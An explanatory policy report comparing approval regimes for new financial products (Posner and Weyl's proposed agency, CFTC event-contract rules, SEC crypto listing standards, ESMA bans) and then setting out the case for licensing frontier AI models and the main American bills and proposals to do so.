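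### Who takes the other side of a hedge

The Center for Economic Research and Forecasting also objected that every hedger trades with a speculator, so even a contract with enormous hedging demand would show 50% speculative use. Speculators let hedgers trade quickly and reveal information through their bets. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, called the resulting prices a public good. The law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market argued that people can learn a great deal even from credit default swaps about whether borrowers are likely to repay.

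The 50% figure depends on a different definition of speculation from Posner and Weyl's. They ask whether a trade reduces the total risk that the two sides bear. An investor with money in many assets can bear a farmer's price risk more easily than the farmer can, so a trade between them counts as insurance even though the investor owns no wheat.

This definition answers the objection in theory but is hard to apply. Suppose a farmer sells a wheat contract to a trader in the morning. The trader sells it to a second trader at noon, who sells it to a miller in the afternoon. By evening the farmer and the miller have both hedged, and the traders hold nothing. There were three trades, each with two sides, and the traders took four of the six sides. An agency that counted sides would conclude that two-thirds of the activity was speculation. But without the traders, the farmer would have had to wait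 for the miller. To get the right answer, the agency would need to know what each party held at the end of the day and what else they owned.

Posner and Weyl have a better answer about information. They accept that speculation in commodity futures produces useful prices, but not that credit default swaps do. They cite the economist Stefano Giglio, who found that investors could already judge a borrower's risk of default by comparing the yields on its bonds with those on US Treasury bonds. These comparisons did not predict defaults any better after the swaps market grew rapidly. The price of a swap is also hard to interpret, since it partly reflects the chance that the seller will fail.

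### Products that looked safe before 2008

Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* concludes that such an agency, had it existed in 1998 or 2004, would have approved the mortgage products that later caused trouble. Rising house prices were keeping defaults low. Regulators who saw a bubble thought that the risk was small or that they should not intervene, and politicians wanted more people to own homes. An official who complained in 2002 that too much money was going into housing would not have kept the job for long.

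The default figures also looked excellent, even after mass downgrades began in July 2007. That September, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) calculated that only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top grade, had ever defaulted, according to the Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

The reply is that Posner and Weyl's main test does not depend on whether a product looks safe. CDOs let investors bet on how many borrowers would default at the same time, a risk that Posner and Weyl think hardly anyone needed to insure. The main attraction of CDOs was that they turned risky debts into AAA-rated securities. An official could have noticed this in 1998 without predicting a fall in house prices. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also rejected the claim that no one could have foreseen or prevented the crisis.

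But Posner and Weyl gave their verdict on CDOs in 2012, when everyone knew what had happened. Their test would probably have approved ordinary mortgage securities, which spread risk among investors and raised money for home loans. Reason Foundation's objection is therefore strong for those securities but weaker for the CDOs that banks built from them.

### Officials who are too cautious or too friendly

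Truth on the Market predicted that a financial agency would share the FDA's bias towards refusal. Posner and Weyl doubt the bias would be as strong in finance, where the harm is less vivid than a birth defect.

Reason Foundation feared that the agency would be too lenient, since its staff would want jobs at the firms they regulated. Cochrane feared politics as well as regulatory capture, and argued that a standard as vague as social utility would leave a rejected firm with no clear way to prove its case. Posner and Weyl answered that capture theory, taken as a general rule, would justify abolishing every agency, and that industries usually oppose new regulators. They added that new financial products mostly open new markets, so established firms would have little reason to use the agency against rivals.

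That last point is hard to reconcile with their claim that a false refusal does little harm. If existing products already let people hedge well, a useful new one will probably compete with them, so the dealers who sell the old ones have a reason to want it stopped. Posner and Weyl also leave the role of the courts to later work, so they do not really answer Cochrane's worry about rejected firms. Caution and capture can also occur together, since officials might be strict with an unfamiliar newcomer and lenient with a bank whose staff they have known for years.

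### The same contract under another name

Posner and Weyl admit that defining a product may be their hardest problem. They ask whether sellers should have needed approval for the first credit default swap, the first one sold to someone who did not own the bond, or the first one on Greek government debt. They tentatively choose the first swap of any kind. Later sellers could apply for permission to offer it for other uses.

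A bank could write a one-off contract that has the same effect as a refused product. Posner and Weyl would have the agency and the courts judge the contract by its effect rather than its wording. They expect some evasion, but a product that a bank must tailor to each customer is expensive and unlikely to spread far. This is a good reply if the danger comes mainly from widespread use, as Pielke and The Economist think.

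The agency must decide whether one-off deals need approval. If they do, officials must review huge numbers of private contracts, and Cochrane's complaint that this would overturn centuries of contract law becomes hard to dismiss. If they don't, many products will already be in use when the agency first sees them. It might then review a product only when an exchange or dealer wants to standardise it. Officials would have real trades to study, which should improve their forecasts, but the public would no longer be protected from the start. Customers could also do the deal in another country, a problem that The Economist raised and that Posner and Weyl thought needed more research.

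### How the top-rated mortgage securities turned out

Credit ratings are a useful test of whether financial products can be judged in advance, because private agencies rated securities before they were sold and official rules relied on the ratings. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some investors could buy only those. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

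*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk, and these ratings are usually described as worthless. But a downgrade is a new forecast, and investors lose money only if payments stop. For *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) therefore assembled payment data on 143,232 securities backed by home loans without a guarantee from a government agency. They added up the losses through 2013 on those issued in 2008 or earlier. About 87% of the securities by value had started with a AAA rating.

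| Group of mortgage securities | Share of principal lost by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|
| All AAA | 2.3% |
| AAA, issued 2006–2008 | Nearly 5% |
| AAA, backed by subprime loans | 0.42% |
| AAA, backed by subprime loans, issued 2006–2008 | Under 0.7% |
| All ratings together | 6.5% |
| Rated below investment grade | Over 50% |

Among AAA securities, those backed by subprime loans did best, which is surprising because these loans went to borrowers with poor credit. About three-quarters of all AAA securities had little or no loss. The ratings still failed by their own standard, because Moody's expected a AAA security to lose 0.0055% over ten years and the average loss was roughly 400 times that. The final losses might have been worse without the government rescues and very low interest rates that followed the crash.

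Overall, the rating agencies were better at ranking these securities than at estimating how safe they were. AAA securities lost far less than junk, but the agencies badly underestimated the losses that a national fall in house prices would cause in all of them. A good ranking would not be enough for the regulator Posner and Weyl proposed, which would have to decide whether a product's benefits exceeded its harms.

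CDO ratings were much worse. Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out of their data, but they accept that CDO losses were large and say the mistakes with mortgage securities were not comparable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes one manager, Maxim, whose record was typical. Two of its eight mortgage CDOs missed interest payments, even to holders of AAA bonds. The other six were downgraded to junk, including every part that had been rated AAA.

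The difference arose because CDO managers often bought the lower-rated slices of many mortgage securities. Those slices absorb losses before the AAA slices do, so one fall in house prices could wipe out most of a CDO's pool at once. The CDO's rating therefore depended almost entirely on a guess about how closely the losses were linked, and there was little data on how risky mortgages perform when prices fall across the country.

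### When states decided which shares people could buy

Until 1996 many American states used merit review, in which officials could bar a share offering they considered unfair or too risky even if the company had disclosed everything the SEC required. In the best-known case, Massachusetts barred Apple's first public offering in December 1980 under rules meant to exclude fashionable companies without solid earnings, according to R Street Institute's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred Genentech*. The title quotes a Massachusetts official on Genentech, which also went on to do extremely well. Apple registered its offering in 27 states but did not try to in Illinois, Texas and four others with strict reviews.

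Accounts differ on why Massachusetts banned the shares. Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is a new financial product “too risky”?* (2010), says the state thought them too risky. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say the price was too high. Both may be right, since many states capped the price of new shares based on past earnings and assets.

Apple's later success does not prove that its shares were safe in 1980, and critics are more likely to remember Apple than companies that went bankrupt. The ban also did limited damage, because Apple could sell its shares elsewhere. Atkins's more serious point is that a federal agency could have stopped the offering everywhere.

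A study of ordinary offerings is better evidence. Hilke (1987), in *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations*, a staff study for the Federal Trade Commission, sampled more than 300 new share offerings from each of 1973, 1976 and 1979, all of which had cleared the SEC. He compared returns on the whole sample with returns on the shares that qualified for sale in states with strict merit review.

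The shares that qualified were about 11% less variable, as the states presumably intended. Their average return was also about 4% lower, though that could have been chance. The states were poor at picking out bad investments. They excluded shares that later did well nearly as often as shares that did badly, and in 1976 and 1979 they let through about 70% of the shares that later trailed the market. They also disagreed with one another. Most offerings failed to qualify in at least one strict state, but hardly any failed in all of them. Hilke thought the overall pattern looked close to random.

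His results for mutual funds were similar. The funds that strict states commonly excluded, but other states allowed, included many that invested in new technology, gold and oil. These did significantly better than the market even after he adjusted for risk.

The study groups companies that never applied in a state with those the state refused, so it measures the effect of the whole system, not only officials' judgement. It also omits offerings made within a single state, because shares blocked there had no market price to follow. Merit review may have stopped frauds among these small local offerings without the study detecting it. The study is still strong evidence that state officials added little foresight about larger offerings that had already met federal disclosure rules.

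Firms can also misjudge their own products. The Chicago exchange that listed the house price derivatives described earlier presumably expected far more trading than it got. If a sponsor with money at stake can be that wrong, an agency that relies on the sponsor's forecast will start with the same error. But one failure doesn't show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the exchange's forecast with the trading that followed for every new futures contract. They would also need to know who traded, since a contract that nobody uses wastes its sponsor's money but does little other harm.

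### Which failures an agency could mend

The crisis combined a lack of information, bad incentives and harm at the level of the whole financial system, though critics often treat it as a failure of foresight. An approval agency would help with some of these three problems more than others.

An agency can demand information that a firm already has, such as who is likely to buy a product and how much capital it will save them, but not facts that nobody has. In 2004 neither the banks nor the rating agencies had seen the new mortgages go through a national housing slump, and a disclosure requirement would not have produced that information. Provisional approval might help if trouble shows up early, but the securities backed by these mortgages performed well until house prices fell.

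A government agency could probably do the most good by having better incentives than the rating agencies. The companies that issued securities paid for their ratings. In a statement that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published in April 2010, Senator Carl Levin said that the three largest rating agencies had doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex products. Ospina and Uhlig found that data available at the time, such as borrowers' credit scores, could have improved the ratings of securities just below AAA, although they knew in hindsight which data mattered. A government agency that earned nothing from approving a product would have less reason to be generous, but it might still be lenient if its staff wanted jobs at banks or politicians wanted cheap mortgages.

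Harm to the whole financial system would be the hardest kind to prevent by reviewing products. Ospina and Uhlig estimate total losses on the mortgage securities they studied at under $350 billion, less than 2.5% of American GDP, and find it puzzling that these could have set off a worldwide recession. Cochrane explains the crisis as a run, in which lenders hurried to withdraw short-term loans for fear that others would do so first. Downgrades made the crisis worse by forcing some investors to sell. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

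The same security may do little damage if a pension fund holds it for years, and a great deal if a bank has bought it with money it must repay tomorrow. An agency that reads the contract before sale cannot know which of them will own it. Omarova's test for systemic effects at least covers this risk, but the agency would have to keep checking as the market grew. Rules on how much banks borrow, and for how long, deal with the problem more directly. Cochrane considers bank deposits and other short-term debts the most dangerous contracts, but these are centuries old, and Posner and Weyl would exempt existing products from review.

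Cochrane challenged Posner and Weyl to produce one convincing evaluation of an existing security. A better test would use many products. Researchers could collect the documents that firms wrote before launching them, remove the names and any hint of what happened later, and ask a panel to predict how much people would trade each product and how much of that trading would be hedging. They could then compare the predictions with what buyers held. If the panel did no better than the firms' own forecasts or a simple rule of thumb, the case for Posner and Weyl's agency would be very weak. If the panel reliably picked out the products that people used mainly for gambling or to get around rules, Cochrane's main objection would fail.

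Such a test would not show whether the agency could prevent a crisis. To learn that, researchers would need to know who held each product before 2008 and how they had paid for it. If the type of product predicted which firms got into trouble even among firms with similar borrowing, that would be a reason to control products. If borrowing explained nearly all of the difference between firms that got into trouble and those that didn't, regulators would do better to limit borrowing.

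## How financial regulators handle new products in practice

Financial regulators have tried most of the options between requiring approval before sale and letting firms sell new products freely. The longest trial of approval was in American futures markets, where from 1974 to 2000 an exchange could not list a new contract until the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had approved it.

### The economic purpose test

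When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, the House of Representatives wanted to allow only futures contracts that producers and merchants would use for hedging or setting prices. The exchanges objected that it was hard to predict how people would use a new product, much as Cochrane did almost forty years later. The Senate replaced this economic purpose test with a vaguer one, that a contract must not be "contrary to the public interest". But the committee that reconciled the two bills wrote that the Senate's phrase included economic purpose, so the CFTC applied both tests, as Omarova recounts.

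An exchange had to show that commercial users could reasonably be expected to hedge or set prices with the contract more than occasionally. It also had to justify the contract's terms, such as where sellers could deliver grain and how the price changed with its grade, and explain any departure from normal trade practice. The CFTC checked whether the exchange could police trading, and it usually invited public comment. It could order changes to the terms but rarely needed to, because exchanges generally made changes once it signalled a concern.

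The CFTC never refused a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved contracts on consumer prices, barge freight, catastrophe insurance and the temperature in Atlanta. The agency now concludes that the economic purpose test was difficult to apply and did little to identify contracts that should be banned.

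This may be right, but the absence of refusals is weak evidence for it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms don't submit products they expect the regulator to reject, so a strict test could also produce no refusals. Omarova found it hard to tell how rigorously the CFTC had applied the test, and thought its cooperative relationship with a few powerful exchanges made capture more likely. The CFTC also had a reason to play down the test in 2026, when it was defending a market in sports contracts that might well have failed the test.

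An advisory committee had criticised the test as early as 1976. It argued that futures prices guide production and storage, so any contract that people trade actively will normally benefit the economy, while a useless one will attract no trading. This argument is stronger for wheat than for products that appeal mainly to gamblers, since gamblers also trade actively.

### From approval to self-certification

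In the 1990s, banks and professional investors came to dominate futures trading, and the exchanges complained that they were losing business to foreign exchanges and to the unregulated market in private derivatives. In 1997 the CFTC created a fast track that treated some contracts as approved if the agency did not object within ten days. In June 1999 three large exchanges asked it to drop prior approval, and that November it let them list contracts on their own certification. Congress wrote this into law in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. American drug law had moved in the opposite direction, from treating drugs as approved if the regulator did not object to requiring explicit approval.

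An exchange that self-certifies a contract must state, among other things, that traders could not readily manipulate it. If the CFTC doubts this, it can suspend the listing while it brings a false certification case or seeks to change the terms, or it can take enforcement action later. It can use these powers only against contracts that break the rules. To act against a contract that complies but appeals mostly to gamblers, it needs the power over event contracts that Congress gave it in 2010.

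### Event contracts and the public interest

An event contract typically pays a fixed amount, often $1, if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract that pays $1 when a team loses costs 40 cents, traders put the chance of a loss at roughly 40%.

Suppose a hotel near the stadium will earn an extra $50,000 if the team wins and goes on to host another match. For $20,000, it can buy 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the team loses. The hotel then receives $50,000 whether the team wins or loses, and is $30,000 better off after paying for the contracts. A fan who buys the same contracts is betting, and will gain $30,000 or lose $20,000.

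The Dodd-Frank Act allows but does not require the CFTC to block event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. On the Senate floor, Dianne Feinstein said the CFTC should be able to treat a contract as gaming if people would use it mainly to speculate. Posner and Weyl proposed a similar test two years later. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said that contracts on events like the Super Bowl "would be used solely for gambling". But Congress put neither view into the text of the Act.

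In 2011 the CFTC went further and banned the five named categories outright. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), the agency did not define them or require any analysis of the public interest, and nearly every attempt to apply the ban led to a dispute. In 2012 the CFTC blocked political contracts from an exchange called Nadex, using reasoning based on the old economic purpose test that it now considers mistaken. In 2021 another exchange, ErisX, withdrew contracts on American football games before the CFTC had ruled on them, although ErisX had designed them for bookmakers and other businesses with money at stake.

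The decisive case began in 2023, when the CFTC blocked Kalshi, a company that runs a federally registered exchange for event contracts, from offering contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The CFTC therefore had no power to block them, and the court did not need to consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025, after the change of president, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

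### Who regulates a bet on a football match?

By then Kalshi and other exchanges had also begun listing sports contracts. In December 2025, people traded about $6 billion of them through 1.55 million accounts, according to CFTC figures reported in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). That is about $3,900 per account, though the figure counts trading and not losses.

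States license and tax sports betting, or ban it, and many of them regard these contracts as ordinary bets. Kalshi and the CFTC reply that the contracts are swaps, and that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps traded on exchanges it regulates. The legal definition of a swap includes a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A big football match easily fits that description, so a literal reading would also count a bet on the match with a licensed bookmaker as a swap. Since members of the public may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, that reading would make ordinary sportsbooks illegal.

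In October 2026, the CFTC took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition of a swap, while a second rule, still only proposed, would put event contracts in it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Under both rules, two people could make the same bet on the same match, one under state gambling law and the other under federal derivatives law.

The courts disagree about whether the states can intervene. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi in April 2026, and that a large majority of state attorneys general oppose the CFTC's position. In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling. The Sixth Circuit ruled in September on cases from Ohio and Tennessee,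 leaving the appeals courts divided two to one. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and the next day Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions before the Supreme Court and thought the Court would have to take up the question, perhaps within its current term.

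### The rule of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule that replaces the outright ban of 2011. The CFTC will first check whether a contract involves one of the listed activities, which it does only if an event in that activity determines the payout. If so, the CFTC will decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. It must begin a review within ten days of listing, and the review can take up to 90 days, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

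A 90-day review suits a contract on next year's election much better than one on next Sunday's match, which will have paid out long before the review ends unless someone suspends trading. For most sport, a review can therefore only settle whether exchanges may list similar contracts in future. The accounting firm KPMG noted in *Prediction Markets* that, under the June draft, people could trade a contract before the CFTC found it contrary to the public interest. A review under that draft would also end in the exchange's favour if the CFTC issued no adverse order, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

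The CFTC will weigh benefits such as hedging and useful prices against the risks of manipulation and insider trading. It distinguishes contracts on broad results from contracts on single actions in a game, which one player could more easily fix. This distinction is sensible for preventing fraud, but it does not separate insurance from gambling. A contract on a match that nobody can fix may still attract a thousand gamblers for every hotel owner who uses it as insurance. Posner and Weyl would want to know that ratio, but the CFTC has declined to make it decisive.

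The CFTC's main argument for doing so is that people who never trade can still learn from the prices. It cites a Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi's economic contracts, which found that their prices can describe the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives. This supports contracts on inflation or interest rates, since businesses and officials plan around those forecasts. The argument is much weaker for sports contracts, because few important decisions depend on a slightly better forecast of who will win a match. The CFTC also points out that sporting events affect regional economies, so some people have risks to hedge. Lincoln herself wrote to the agency in 2026 that some contracts should be prohibited, and the CFTC takes her letter as support for judging each contract on its merits.

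More evidence should soon be available. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must report event contract data as they do for futures and collect information on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The CFTC could then ask a sample of traders what they stood to lose from the event itself. Identity data alone won't show this, because a hotel owner, for example, could be betting for fun rather than hedging.

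### Generic standards for crypto funds

The SEC has moved away from deciding on each product individually in a different way. An exchange-traded product is a security that trades on a stock exchange and tracks an asset such as gold or bitcoin. Until September 2025, an exchange that wanted to list one that held a cryptocurrency generally had to propose a change to its own rules. The SEC then had up to 240 days to decide whether the change met the law's requirements, including protection against fraud and manipulation.

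For years the SEC refused products that held bitcoin, mainly because it doubted that the exchanges could detect manipulation in the bitcoin market. But it approved products that held bitcoin futures, whose prices closely follow the same market. In August 2023 a federal appeals court found this difference in treatment arbitrary in a case brought by the asset manager Grayscale, and in January 2024 the SEC approved the first group of products that held bitcoin directly. The case shows that a court can limit an approval agency without deciding whether a product is safe, by requiring the agency to explain why it refused a product very similar to one it had approved.

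On 17 September 2025 the SEC approved generic listing standards for products that hold commodities, including cryptocurrencies. An exchange can now list a product that meets them without a separate decision on that product. There are three main ways for the underlying asset to qualify:

- It trades on a market that belongs to an international group of exchanges that share surveillance information.
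- It has had a futures contract on a CFTC-regulated exchange for at least six months, and the two exchanges share surveillance information.
- An exchange-traded fund with at least 40% of its assets exposed to it already trades on a national stock exchange.

The issuer must still register its shares and publish the usual disclosures. Paul Atkins, who had criticised Massachusetts for barring Apple's shares, was by then the SEC's chairman.

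The futures route depends partly on self-certification. An exchange can certify a futures contract on a new cryptocurrency and list it the next working day. Six months later, a stock exchange can list a product that holds the currency itself. This can happen without either the SEC or the CFTC ever deciding whether the currency is a good thing to sell to the public. The SEC is relying on six months of regulated trading to expose serious manipulation. That seems reasonable for a heavily traded currency, but less so for one whose futures hardly anyone buys, because the contract has to be available for six months but doesn't have to trade much.

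### European bans after sale

When ESMA restricted binary options in 2018, it also restricted contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD lets a customer gain or lose from changes in the price of an asset, such as a currency or a share, without owning it. The customer puts down only a fraction of the position's value, so losses can be large and fast. With a deposit of €1,000 and leverage of 200 to 1, the customer has a position worth €200,000, and a price fall of half a percent wipes out the deposit.

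ESMA had evidence that no regulator could have had before these products went on sale. National authorities had examined customers' accounts and found that 74 to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, and that average losses per customer ranged from €1,600 to €29,000 across studies.

A product can be worthwhile even if a high share of its customers lose money. Most people who insure their houses pay more than they get back, but they value the protection. The loss figures for CFDs are persuasive because few retail customers were using CFDs to protect something they owned, and because ESMA also found aggressive marketing and products that customers struggled to understand. Together, these findings justified the restrictions.

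The ban on binary options took effect in July 2018. ESMA kept CFDs on the market. From August, it capped their leverage, with limits ranging from 30 to 1 for major currencies down to 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Firms had to close positions when a customer's funds fell too low, could not pursue customers for more than they had in their accounts, and could no longer offer bonuses to encourage trading. They also had to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money.

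ESMA renewed these temporary measures until mid-2019, by which time most national regulators had adopted permanent versions. Some firms tried to avoid the limits by encouraging customers to register as professionals or to move their accounts to affiliates outside the European Union. Many brokers still report that around 70 to 80% of their retail accounts lose money on CFDs. The measures probably did more to reduce how much customers can lose than to change how many of them lose money, as one would expect from a limit on leverage.

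The binary options that Europe banned and Kalshi's event contracts pay out in the same way but are traded differently. The European firms generally set the price and took the other side of the trade, so they profited when customers lost. Kalshi's customers mostly trade with one another. An American regulator could accept ESMA's evidence and still allow event contracts, though it would need to show that customers do better when they trade on an exchange.

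### Where banks still need permission

The United Arab Emirates still requires approval for some structured products, which are investments whose return depends on other assets, often through a derivative. Since 2009, banks there have had to ask the central bank before selling them to retail customers, including wealthy individuals. Guidance in 2023 required a "no objection certificate" before launch, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Regulatory Framework For Offering Structured Products In The UAE* (2025).

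Banks complained that getting a certificate for every offering was impractical. In October 2024 the central bank published a list of approved products and exempted any bank that had already obtained a certificate for a product on the list, as long as it followed rules that include limits on leverage and a fresh assessment of each customer's appetite for risk every 24 months. A bank still needs a certificate if the product is not on the list or if the bank has not been active in this market. The exemption depends on both the product and the bank, which resembles Omarova's idea that a product may be safe for one firm to sell but not another. It also shows that even a regulator committed to approval may stop reviewing each sale once it has seen enough similar ones.

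European Union law also uses the phrase "product approval", but there it means that a firm must approve its own products. The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Order on Product Approval Procedures* (2023), which implements the EU rules, requires a firm to define which customers a new investment suits and which it doesn't before offering it. The firm must consider what would happen if markets fell, the firm got into difficulty, the product failed commercially, or demand were much higher than expected. It must also check that its profit does not depend on customers doing badly, and assess whether the product could threaten the orderly working of financial markets. After launch, it must keep checking who is buying.

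Posner and Weyl's agency would ask many of the same questions, but under the Danish order no official has to agree with the answers before the sale. The order also exempts products that firms market only to eligible counterparties, which are mainly banks and other large financial institutions. Contracts between such institutions were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, so the procedure protects customers better than it protects the financial system.

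### What the regulator has to know, and when

The economic purpose test required the CFTC to forecast how people would use a contract before anyone had traded it. Under self-certification, the CFTC has one working day to find a fault in the terms. A specialist might notice in that time that a single trader could corner the supply at a delivery point, but could not find out whether most buyers will use the contract to hedge or to gamble.

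Under generic standards, the SEC has to judge, before it sees a product, whether a general feature such as six months of futures trading reliably indicates that an asset is hard to manipulate. A mistake affects every product that qualifies, so the SEC would need to check periodically whether products listed under the standards cause more trouble than those it approved one by one. The UAE's central bank faces a similar problem with its list, although it has examined those products before. Where firms approve their own products, officials mainly have to know whether the firm carried out its review honestly, and they may not check until customers complain.

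ESMA could wait for account records, which are much better evidence than a forecast, but by then customers had already lost money. By the time a regulator has good data, a product may also have many users and powerful supporters. Sports contracts had reached 1.55 million accounts in a month before the CFTC settled how it would judge them. Loss records would also have given little early warning about the mortgage securities of the early 2000s. Intervention after sale works best when harm appears early, in many small losses, and the regulator can still stop the product before the losses become large.

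## The case for licensing frontier models, and the bills that would do it

ESMA could act on binary options because many customers had already lost modest sums. People who want the government to license frontier models fear instead that little will go wrong for a long time and then one event will do enormous damage. Their argument has five premises, which do not all hold for the same companies.

### Five reasons not to wait for harm

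Some harms are too large for anyone to make good afterwards, and courts cannot compensate people who have died. Two of the American proposals of 2026 set the threshold for such harms at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone release a biological weapon. But knowing how large a disaster could be is not enough for an official to decide which models to refuse, because nobody can yet estimate how likely a particular model is to cause one.

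Shavell's model showed that liability works badly when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $50 million. If $200 million of extra testing would remove the risk, the public would gain five times what the testing costs, but the developer would be $150 million worse off. A critic can reply that compulsory insurance would make developers pay for much of this risk without letting officials choose which models to allow.

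A release may also be irreversible. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, and a user who has learned how to make a weapon keeps that knowledge after the developer switches the model off. But most leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and can withdraw a model quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so within hours in June 2026.

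A firm that delays a release for more testing loses business to rivals that don't. Suppose two developers can each release a model now or spend three more months testing it. If both wait, each earns 10. If only one waits, it earns 5 and its rival earns 12. If both release now, each earns 7, because accidents put off customers. Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. A rule that makes both wait solves the problem, unless a third developer in a country without the rule releases first and takes their customers.

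The last premise is that outsiders cannot inspect a model unless the developer agrees or the law requires it. The most capable independent testers are a few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). This is a good argument for compulsory access but a weaker one for licensing, since Congress could require developers to open their models to inspection and still let them release without permission.

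Together, the premises support licensing most strongly when a small company wants to publish the weights of a very capable model, because the company could not pay for a disaster or undo the release. The largest developers can pay more and can usually withdraw their models, so the case for licensing them depends more on competition, secrecy and the size of the possible harm.

### Who wants licensing, and in what form

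An early statement of the argument is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues at AI companies, universities and research institutes. They named three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly to others. They wanted safety standards, registration with the government and a way to enforce the standards, and they discussed licensing as one option for enforcement. They offered these ideas as a starting point and left much of the design open.

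Others began with drug regulation. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA to propose checkpoints at which developers would have to show a regulator evidence of safety, with scrutiny continuing after release. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's demands for evidence had helped create a field of expertise about drugs. If so, weak tests are not a conclusive reason to postpone approval, because requiring tests might lead to better ones. The Washington Examiner piece makes a similar argument for licensing private testers, but concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe.

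U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that an advanced system could not enter commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, supports the bill. Its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, points out that the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The recommendation could include licensing or a new agency, and the bill lists nationalisation among the ways to prevent or manage superintelligence.

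Support has also come from inside the industry. In an essay in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal is narrower than a licence, because a developer could release a model unless the government found a reason to stop it.

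Days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline with an export control letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that Congress should act because, if officials are going to switch models on and off anyway, a law should give them meaningful standards and a defined process. Someone who doubts all five premises and distrusts the government could still accept this argument, because a well-drafted law might leave officials with less power than they have now.

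### What each proposal would require

Members of Congress and Anthropic have put forward very different schemes. The table sets the main ones against the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal.

| Proposal | Models covered | If the government does nothing | Who must prove what | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Advanced AI systems | A system that has not met the criteria stays out of commerce | The developer, that its system meets the criteria | The Department of Energy, with outside evaluators |
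| Warner's Secure AI Act | Models that are, or could become, good at dangerous tasks | Release goes ahead after 21 days | Nobody has to prove that the model is safe or unsafe | The National Security Agency |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The most capable models | Release apparently goes ahead | Unsettled, but a developer would have to go to court to overturn a block | Still in dispute in September 2026 |
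| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Release goes ahead | The government, to a court, that the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release goes ahead | The Commerce Secretary, that the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models | Release apparently goes ahead | Developers must show their safety work; the standard for stopping a model is serious and immediate danger | Outside reviewers |

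### Measuring capability or counting computation

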